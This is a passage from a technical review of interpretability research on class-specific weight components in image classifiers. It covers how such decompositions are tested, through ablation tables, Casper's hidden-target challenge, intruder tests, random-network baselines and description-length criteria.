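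Even in the most successful cases, modules still shared weights in the early layers. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, two modules shared more than 99% of their weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, and less than 0.15% in the last three. Ngo and colleagues connect this with the edges and textures that early layers usually detect. The class-specific parts are therefore in the late layers, and they depend on earlier parts that nearly every class uses.

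Accuracy also depends on how strong the penalty is. Raising β in MODA reduced the similarity between classes but lowered accuracy, while raising α increased both. Ngo and colleagues chose their settings as a compromise, so the 0.2-point average loss was measured at a setting picked partly because accuracy held up there.

### Making single units more or less selective

To test whether networks benefit from units that prefer one class, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed how selective the units became during training. Removing a selective unit from a finished network cannot answer this question, because the rest of the network adapted to that unit during training and several units may serve the same function.

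They used the selectivity index from earlier work on single units. If a is a unit's average activity on the class it responds to most, and b is its average activity on the other classes, the index is

(a − b)/(a + b)

A unit with an average activity of 3 on one class and 1 on the rest has an index of 0.5. The loss is then

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

where the average runs first over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A positive α makes units more selective, and a negative one makes them less so. The output layer is exempt, since it has to be selective for the network to classify anything.

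The main experiment trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% and average selectivity was 0.35, which corresponds to a unit that responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary network's. Accuracy fell further once selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

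When α was positive, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest value tested, and it was about 25% at α = 5. Accuracy was six points higher at α = −2 than at α = 2, although the penalties were equally strong. Leavitt and Morcos repeated each setting 20 times from different random starting points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy in any of the networks, though it did not improve all of them. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut by 60% with no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by about 95% lowered accuracy by two points. A version of VGG-16 lost half a point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level. Increasing selectivity harmed both networks.

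The network could have reduced the penalty without losing class-specific information by spreading that information over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed much of the selectivity, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. This matters for class-specific components because a readout direction is itself a linear combination of units, so a network can have a clear direction for each class near its output even when few single units are class-selective.

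Higher selectivity may do so much damage because it removes features that several classes share. Suppose a curve detector has an average activity of 1 on 3s, 5s and 8s and 0 on the other seven digits. Its preferred class gives a = 1, and the other nine average b = 2/9, so its selectivity index is 0.64. It can reach an index of 1 only if it stops responding to two of its three digits. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out another explanation, that units had gone silent on most inputs, but their experiment didn't identify which features the network lost.

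This damage is hard to reconcile with the results for MODA, which also pushes units towards fewer classes but often did little harm. One difference is that MODA also rewards similarity within a class, which the selectivity penalty does not, and MODA's accuracy rose when that reward was larger. The choice of layers seems less important, since Leavitt and Morcos found similar results when they applied their penalty only to the first three or last three layers. Neither team tested the other's penalty, so it is unknown how much each difference matters.

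### Penalties that make weights orthogonal

Training can also encourage orthogonality, whereas an eigendecomposition imposes it afterwards. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this for whole tasks in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. In task arithmetic, people fine-tune one pretrained network separately on several tasks and record each change in the weights. Adding several of these changes to the original weights should produce a network that can do all the tasks. This works well only if the change for one task does not interfere with the others, a property called weight disentanglement.

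Liu and colleagues trace disentanglement to what they call task-feature specialisation, in which the network uses different internal features for different tasks. They prove that specialisation is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes the corresponding weight vectors orthogonal. In their account, orthogonality is therefore a sign of separate features and not a direct cause of disentanglement.

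Specialisation is difficult to enforce directly, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely holds in full. Their method, OrthoReg, instead targets its visible consequence, an orthogonal internal structure in the weight changes, by penalising changes that lack this structure during fine-tuning. They prove that this promotes disentanglement, and in their experiments it significantly improved several task arithmetic methods.

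If a network was free to learn other weights, finding orthogonal weights for different classes makes it more likely that the classes have separate features. Orthogonality is not evidence of this when the method guarantees it, as an eigendecomposition does. After training with an orthogonality penalty, the angles are partly the result of the penalty, so other evidence is needed to show that the features are separate.

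The practical result carries over less well to classes learned together from scratch, because they have no pretrained weights to build on. OrthoReg separates changes to a pretrained network, whose weights can already hold whatever the tasks have in common.

Without a common base, a penalty on similarity between class vectors also penalizes the features those classes share. Suppose the three entries of a vector stand for a lower curve, an upper bulge and a flat top bar. The digit 3 uses the curve and the bulge, (1, 1, 0), and the digit 5 uses the curve and the bar, (1, 0, 1). The cosine between them is 0.5, so the penalty would discourage use of the shared curve. If a common base supplies the curve, (1, 0, 0), the remaining changes are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal, and both digits keep the curve.

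The outcome depends on the choice of base. If the base is the average of the two digits, (1, 0.5, 0.5), the remainders are (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. Anyone who adapted OrthoReg to classes would need to decide what belongs in the base, which is much the same problem as deciding which features the classes share.

### Describing each class with shared features

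*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and built sharing into the classifier. Its Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model describes each class by a small set of features, typically five, that other classes also use. A class's logit is the unweighted sum of its features, with no added constant.

For photographs of 200 bird species, the model selects 50 of the 2,048 features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. It uses five features for each species, so each feature serves 20 species on average. Fifty features can form more than two million sets of five, far more than are needed to give each species its own set.

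The researchers first train an ordinary network, with an extra term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. They then choose the features and assign them to classes in a single optimisation, which maximises

Σ A_cd − Σ R_de + Σ b_d

The first sum runs over every class c and each feature d assigned to it, where A_cd is the correlation between the feature's activity and class membership. The second runs over pairs of selected features, where R_de is large if features d and e correlate with the same classes. The third favours features that respond to a small area of the image. Every class must have exactly five features, and no two classes may have the same five. The researchers then fix these assignments and fine-tune the network so that each feature adapts to all of its classes.

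The result makes classes easy to compare. In one of their examples, Rottweilers and Dobermans have four features in common and differ only in one that responds to the head. The four shared features add the same amount to both logits and cancel in the difference:

logit of Rottweiler − logit of Doberman = Rottweiler head feature − Doberman head feature

The shared features still matter because they separate both breeds from other classes. Listing only a breed's class-specific features would leave out most of its logit.

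Norrenbrock and colleagues also explain why limiting only the number of features per class produces class detectors. PIP-Net, an earlier model, limits the features for each class but not the total number. On the bird photographs it uses 731 features for 200 species, and many of these serve only one or a few species. Describing a class by a feature that already detects it is very short but uninformative. If there are fewer features than classes, some features have to serve several classes. The number of features a network's designers allow can therefore affect how class-specific its features look.

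The QPM paper evaluates interpretability through measurable properties, including whether features are general (useful to several classes instead of detecting one), whether they are diverse, and whether classes that look alike to people have similar sets of features. The bird photographs come with human descriptions of each species, which serve as the standard for this last property. QPM was more accurate than other models that rely on compact descriptions, including on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some gap to ordinary networks remains, so forced sharing also reduces accuracy, though part of the gap may come from limiting the model to 50 features and equal weights.

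### Do related classes cost more to separate?

One would expect dog breeds to be harder to pull apart than a random mix of objects, because breeds have so many features in common. Ngo and colleagues trained networks on 100 dog breeds and on 100 random ImageNet classes, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points:

| Network | MwT, random classes | MwT, dog breeds | MODA, random classes | MODA, dog breeds |
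|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | −13.7 | −12.9 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | −8.1 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| MobileNet | −61.8 | −57.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Neither method lost more on dog breeds. MwT lost slightly less, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Class similarity also can't explain why MwT lost so much more than MODA, because both trained on the same images. The method itself, its settings and the size of the network are better explanations.

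Classes seemed to continue sharing more when they were similar. With MODA, the shared part of a typical module was 94% for dog breeds and 88% for random classes in VGG-16, and 98% and 95% in MobileNet. In ResNet-18, it was at least 99% for both.

Digits show the same tendency. They have many strokes in common, while the classes of CIFAR-10 range from frogs to aeroplanes. In all three networks, MODA's modules for house numbers shared a larger part of their weights than its modules for CIFAR-10. In VGG-16, for example, they shared 67%, compared with 52% for CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues also found more overlap between modules for house numbers, but a smaller loss of accuracy. The loss could be smaller because house numbers are easier to classify and have about twelve times as many training images.

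A penalty on sharing competes with the classification loss, so training can preserve useful shared features despite the penalty. Related classes may then overlap more while accuracy stays the same. Measuring how much accuracy they lose when separated would require holding overlap at the same level for related classes, such as dog breeds, and random classes, and comparing the loss in accuracy for each group.

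## How the components are tested

Every method of splitting weights returns components, whether or not they correspond to anything the network learned. Researchers use several tests to check for this correspondence, but a poor decomposition can pass most of them.

### Adding the components back up

The easiest test to pass is reconstruction, which means adding up the components and comparing the sum with the original weights. An exact match shows that the decomposition leaves nothing out, but it is no evidence that the individual components mean anything. For a matrix with 300 columns, one can pick any 300 linearly independent reading directions, even random ones, and find writing directions that make the sum exact.

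A method that fails this test can still be useful for editing, as ASPD was for Cao and colleagues. Reconstruction matters mainly for the claim that the components divide the weights among themselves.

### Accuracy with few components

In a truncation test, researchers keep only the strongest components and measure the remaining accuracy. Random reading directions would usually fail this test because each would carry only a small part of the computation. Pearce and colleagues needed only about ten eigenvectors per digit, so those eigenvectors capture most of what the network uses on the test images.

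On this test, however, a decomposition that merges features can score better than one that separates them. In the three-class example, the best single component for class A was a mixture of s and p.

Truncation also needs a baseline, since some eigenvalues of any matrix are larger than others. Pearce and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues for the language-model feature that responds to negations beside those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries had the same spread, and the feature's two large eigenvalues stood out.

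### Agreement between training runs

If networks trained from different starting points yield similar components, the components are not accidents of one run. The leading digit eigenvectors are fairly similar across runs. But a method can also give similar results because it makes the same mistake every time. For example, a method that blends s and p would return that blend for every network that learned both. Even a method that ignored the network and returned the average training image of each digit would give identical results across runs.

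Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because VPD's subcomponents often had no close match between two runs on the same language model. Repeating the decomposition on the same network doesn't test eigenvectors, because a matrix with distinct eigenvalues always gives the same result. Agreement between eigenvectors is informative only when they come from different networks.

### Removing one component at a time

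None of these tests connects a component to a class. An ablation table does. Let D_rc be the accuracy that class c loses when someone removes component r:

D_rc = accuracy on class c before removal − accuracy on class c after removal

Each component has a row and each class has a column. A simple specificity score for component r is the share of the damage that falls on the worst-hit class:

S_r = max_c D_rc / Σ_c D_rc

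with negative entries, where removal improves accuracy, counted as zero. The score is 1 if only one class suffers and 1/K if K classes suffer equally.

The following numbers are invented. They describe a network that distinguishes the digits 3, 5 and 1, with losses in percentage points:

| Component | Images that activate it most | Loss on 3s | Loss on 5s | Loss on 1s | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
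| Lower curve | All 3s | 12 | 18 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Upper bulge | All 3s | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Upright stroke | All 1s | 0 | 2 | 38 | 0.95 |

Judging by its top images, the lower curve belongs to the digit 3. Removing it does more damage to 5s.

This can happen because how strongly a component activates on a class doesn't determine how much the network needs it to classify that class correctly. Suppose the curve is boldest in 3s, where it adds 6 points to the correct logit's lead over the logit for 1. A typical 3 has a lead of 10, partly because of its upper bulge, so it still leads by 4 without the curve. In a typical 5, the curve adds only 3 points, but the lead is only 2, so without those points the network classifies the image as a 1.

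The bed detector that Zhou and colleagues removed from a scene classifier is a real case of damage spread over several classes.

The specificity score means little without the size of the accuracy loss. MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, so if removing a component makes the network misclassify one more 3 and changes nothing else, accuracy on 3s falls by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the component gets a perfect score of 1. Noise also inflates the score, because the score uses whichever class has the largest measured loss. One remedy is to identify the most affected class on half of the test images and calculate its share of the total loss on the other half. Another is to compare the component with random ones of the same size, as Cao and colleagues did for their weight edits.

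A high score shows that the network needs the component mainly for one class when the other components are left in place. Finding out which logits the component affects requires measuring the logits directly.

Ablation can also miss that two classes share a feature. If a decomposition gives the digits 3 and 5 separate copies of the lower curve, both copies may look highly specific, so one also has to compare their reading directions. The opposite error occurs when either of two components is enough to recognize a 3. Removing one at a time then does no damage, so both rows contain only zeros. Removing components in pairs would reveal this, but 100 components form 4,950 pairs.

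### Casper's hidden target image

A stricter test uses a network for which the researchers know the right answer. In February 2023, Stephen Casper invented a rule that labelled about half of the MNIST images 1 and the rest 0. Casper trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and it classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Casper then challenged others to recover the rule from the network, because he wanted them to work on a problem they had not picked for its convenience.

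The rule labeled each image by its L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between pixels) from a hidden target, a handwritten 1. Casper later explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that images at a small or large distance from the target had the label 1, and images at a medium distance had the label 0.

*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) found that the network contained two groups of detectors. Of the 200 units in its last hidden layer, 48 responded to images like the target, 31 responded to images like its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. The network output 1 if either group responded strongly enough. The paper's version of the rule used the dot product of the image with the target minus a uniform grey, and it matched the network's output on 96.2% of images.

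Their dot product looks different from Casper's distance, but the two are nearly equivalent. Suppose every pixel of the target t is either 0 or 1, and every pixel of the image x lies between 0 and 1. Where the target is 1, the difference is 1 − x_i, and where it is 0, the difference is x_i. Adding these up gives

Σ |x_i − t_i| = n − 2 x · (t − ½)

where n is the number of pixels at which the target is 1. A small distance therefore means a large dot product, and a large distance means a small one. Real digits have some grey pixels, so the match is only approximate.

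Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then removed each group of detectors. They first set the units to zero, which gave misleading results. The negative detectors were normally below zero, so setting them to zero pushed almost every image towards the answer 1. They then set each unit to its lowest value over the dataset instead. Removing the target detectors this way reduced accuracy to chance on images that resembled the target and hardly affected it on images that resembled the negative. Removing the negative detectors had the reverse effect.

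The study's most demanding check was causal scrubbing. It replaced each unit's activity with that unit's activity on another image, chosen so that the swap should not matter if the study's explanation was right. The network's answers stayed the same in 93–94% of cases.

Casper's network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues could not decompose it and trained a bilinear network on the same task. They described the rule as high cosine similarity to the target image or its negative. When they decomposed the difference between the two outputs, they consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or near zero. Its eigenvector looked like the target and was enough to perform the task by itself. It also responds to the negative, because its dot product with the input is squared. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit details of the training images, and they disappeared with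 stronger regularization.

This task needed biases, unlike the ordinary digit task. The reason follows from the formula. An image has the label 1 when its dot product with v = t − ½ lies outside a certain band, which is the same as saying that

(v · x − m)² is greater than w²

where m is the middle of the band and w is half its width. In the solution by Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, the band runs from about −17,300 to −7,800, so m is far from zero. A bilinear layer without biases computes only products of pixels and cannot subtract m. Pearce and colleagues found that such a network instead fitted patterns in the data that did not generalize well.

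The eigenvectors clearly passed this test, but the test favoured them because the rule is a single squared dot product, which is what one eigenvector computes. The target had no other feature to blend with, and there was only one contrast between classes, so the result gives little evidence about strokes that several digits share. Pearce and colleagues also had the published solution, so they knew what a correct eigenvector would look like. A harder test could hide several overlapping targets, one of them used by two classes, and check whether the method returned the targets or blends of them.

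Recovering a rule is not always evidence about a network's internal parts. Casper regretted including a picture of the target as a hint, because one person used it to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network.

A network does not necessarily learn the rule behind its labels, either. In a companion challenge, a small transformer was trained on pairs of numbers labeled by a complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but argued that recovering the rule from it was impractical. Casper accepted this and concluded that the network seemed to interpolate between nearby examples. A decomposition that returned the original rule would therefore have described the network incorrectly.

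### Spotting the intruder

Often nobody knows the right answer, so researchers ask people or language models whether a component makes sense. The intruder test scores this. In Cao and colleagues' version, a language model sees four examples from one component and one intruder, and has to pick out the intruder, so guessing scores 0.20.

Scores between 0.20 and 1 are easier to read with a simple model of the judge. If the judge recognizes the pattern in a fraction k of cases and guesses in the rest, the score is

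k + (1 − k)/5

A score of 0.60, about what ASPD achieved on the larger models, then corresponds to recognizing the pattern half the time.

Passing shows only that the examples have something in common. The network needs the lower curve in the invented table more for 5s than for 3s, but the curve would still pass easily if the intruder came from the upright stroke, because a 1 is easy to spot among four 3s. It would do badly if the intruder came from the upper bulge, because the intruder would be another 3. The score therefore depends partly on how different the components are from one another. VPD's components overlapped heavily on one of the larger models, which may have contributed to its chance-level score there.

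Cao and colleagues also checked whether what a component responds to is related to what it writes. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found the feature that each component affected most. A language model then compared examples that activated the component with examples that activated the feature. It rated ASPD's pairs as more alike than random pairs on all three models, but it did not do so for VPD's pairs on Gemma-2-2B.

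People who look at pictures of components face a similar problem. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the most strongly activating examples can mislead and that people can find plausible explanations for arbitrary directions.

### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a problem similar to one neuroscientists demonstrated in 2009. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran the standard analysis of the time. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should run their methods on networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question.

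Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to compare trained language models with random ones. The trained models came from the Pythia family and had from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. For the random models, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the original embeddings, and also used the models as they were before training. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell which words had activated the feature.

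In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. A control in which every occurrence of a word had a fresh random embedding scored near chance, so the test did not give everything a high score. Random weights seem to preserve enough of the structure of text for an autoencoder to find features. In trained models, these features became less tied to single words in later layers, while in random models they stayed simple.

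Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead, fixing either the directions of the features or their patterns of activity at random values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of causal editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The editing result is more worrying because an intervention is usually stronger evidence than a description.

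*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations on two image datasets. The paper's own matching scores and a measure called TAPAScore clearly separated the trained autoencoders from both, but on another measure, CKNNA, the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones.

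These results all concern activations, so they don't directly discredit components of weights. The eigenvectors of a random bilinear layer would be random directions and would probably look like noise, unlike the digit eigenvectors. An untrained network is therefore a fairly easy baseline for the digit eigenvectors to beat.

A better baseline keeps the trained weights and changes only how they are split. *The Dead Salmons* paper suggests random rotations as one such baseline. For class A in the three-class example, one could rotate s and p into other pairs that add up to the same matrix and run the same test on each pair. If the rotated pairs scored as well as the original, the test would give no reason to prefer s and p. Twenty random pairs are enough for a basic check, because if the original beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

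### Many explanations for one network

Even a method that beats random baselines may return only one of many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. In a network that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 parts that gave the right outputs with everything else removed. Each part could be interpreted in about 536 ways on average, with each interpretation assigning a logic gate to every unit.

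They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 such places, with perfect matches for both algorithms even when they intervened on the steps. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

The same problem occurred with real images. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. In its last few layers, which had only three units each, they found 3,209 different parts that could each do what those layers do. Each part would pass a truncation test, so passing the test is very weak evidence that a particular set of components is the right one.

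Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Similarly, class A alone cannot single out the feature s, but a joint decomposition of A and B can. A network with ten classes may therefore have fewer alternative explanations than one with a single output, though nobody has counted them for a ten-digit classifier.

*The Dead Salmons* paper separates two causes of this ambiguity. One is that many descriptions can fit the same observations, in which case it helps to allow only simpler ones. The other is that a network can have several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the output. It then helps to intervene in more ways, for example by swapping activity between images as well as deleting it. Neither remedy always leaves a single explanation, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest one was not enough in their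 networks.

If the goal is to stop a network from recognizing 3s, it is enough to find a component whose removal does that, and it matters little whether removing another would also work. But calling a component the network's detector for 3s requires showing that removing other components doesn't have the same effect.

### Counting the bits in an explanation

If several decompositions pass every test, one could choose the shortest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this idea into a formal framework. They measure an explanation in bits and divide the cost of describing a network into two parts:

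total cost = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The first part is the explanation's complexity, and the second measures its faithfulness, since a more faithful explanation needs fewer corrections. They set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it, rather than minimizing the total.

Each component's description must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild that component to within a chosen error. "Responds to 3s" would fail, because many different reading directions respond to 3s. This requirement is stricter than requiring the whole network to give the right outputs, since errors in two components could cancel.

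Complexity also has two parts. One is the length of a description of the components and their connections, which a computer can calculate. The other is the effort of relating each component to concepts that people understand, which depends on the person. Shortening the description improves the overall score only if it removes at least as many bits as it adds in human effort. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion.

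The worked example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that identifies two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or connection in the diagram counts as 16.

| Version | Weights | Boxes and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share a hidden layer | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Colour part no longer reads the hidden layer | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

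The last step separates animals from colours and saves 80 bits. This works because the colour part did not depend on the hidden layer, so cutting the connection does not change the network's behaviour.

The same code favours shared components over class-specific ones when classes really use the same feature. For example, suppose a curve detector reads 64 inputs and serves three digits. A single shared detector needs 64 weights to read the curve and three to pass it on to the logits, which take 536 bits in total. Three separate copies need 192 weights, or 1,536 bits. A few extra connections at 16 bits each cannot make up the 1,000-bit difference.

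The three-class example is a closer call. Describing classes A and B with s, p and t takes three directions, while their separate eigenvectors take four. But orthogonal vectors are cheaper to write down, because each one restricts the next. In n dimensions, a direction takes n − 1 numbers, or n − 2 if it must be orthogonal to one already given. Adding four strengths in each case, the costs are

shared directions: 3(n − 1) + 4 = 3n + 1

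separate eigenvectors: 2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + 4 = 4n − 2

With three inputs, the shared version and the eigenvectors both take 10 numbers, so neither gives a shorter code. This is because two different planes in three-dimensional space always meet in a line, so any two classes with two features each can be described as sharing one. In a layer with 300 inputs, the shared version takes 901 numbers and the eigenvectors take 1,198. Two planes in a space that large almost never meet in a line by chance, so a shared direction there is a real regularity.

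Some decompositions can't be distinguished by description length. For example, if two features serve only the digit 3, rotating them into another pair gives an equally long description. The result also depends on the code, and Gauderis and colleagues chose their simple one for illustration. They prove that shorter descriptions are better explanations if the code gives shorter descriptions to components that people find easier to understand. Only experiments with people could establish whether a given code does so for strokes and digits.
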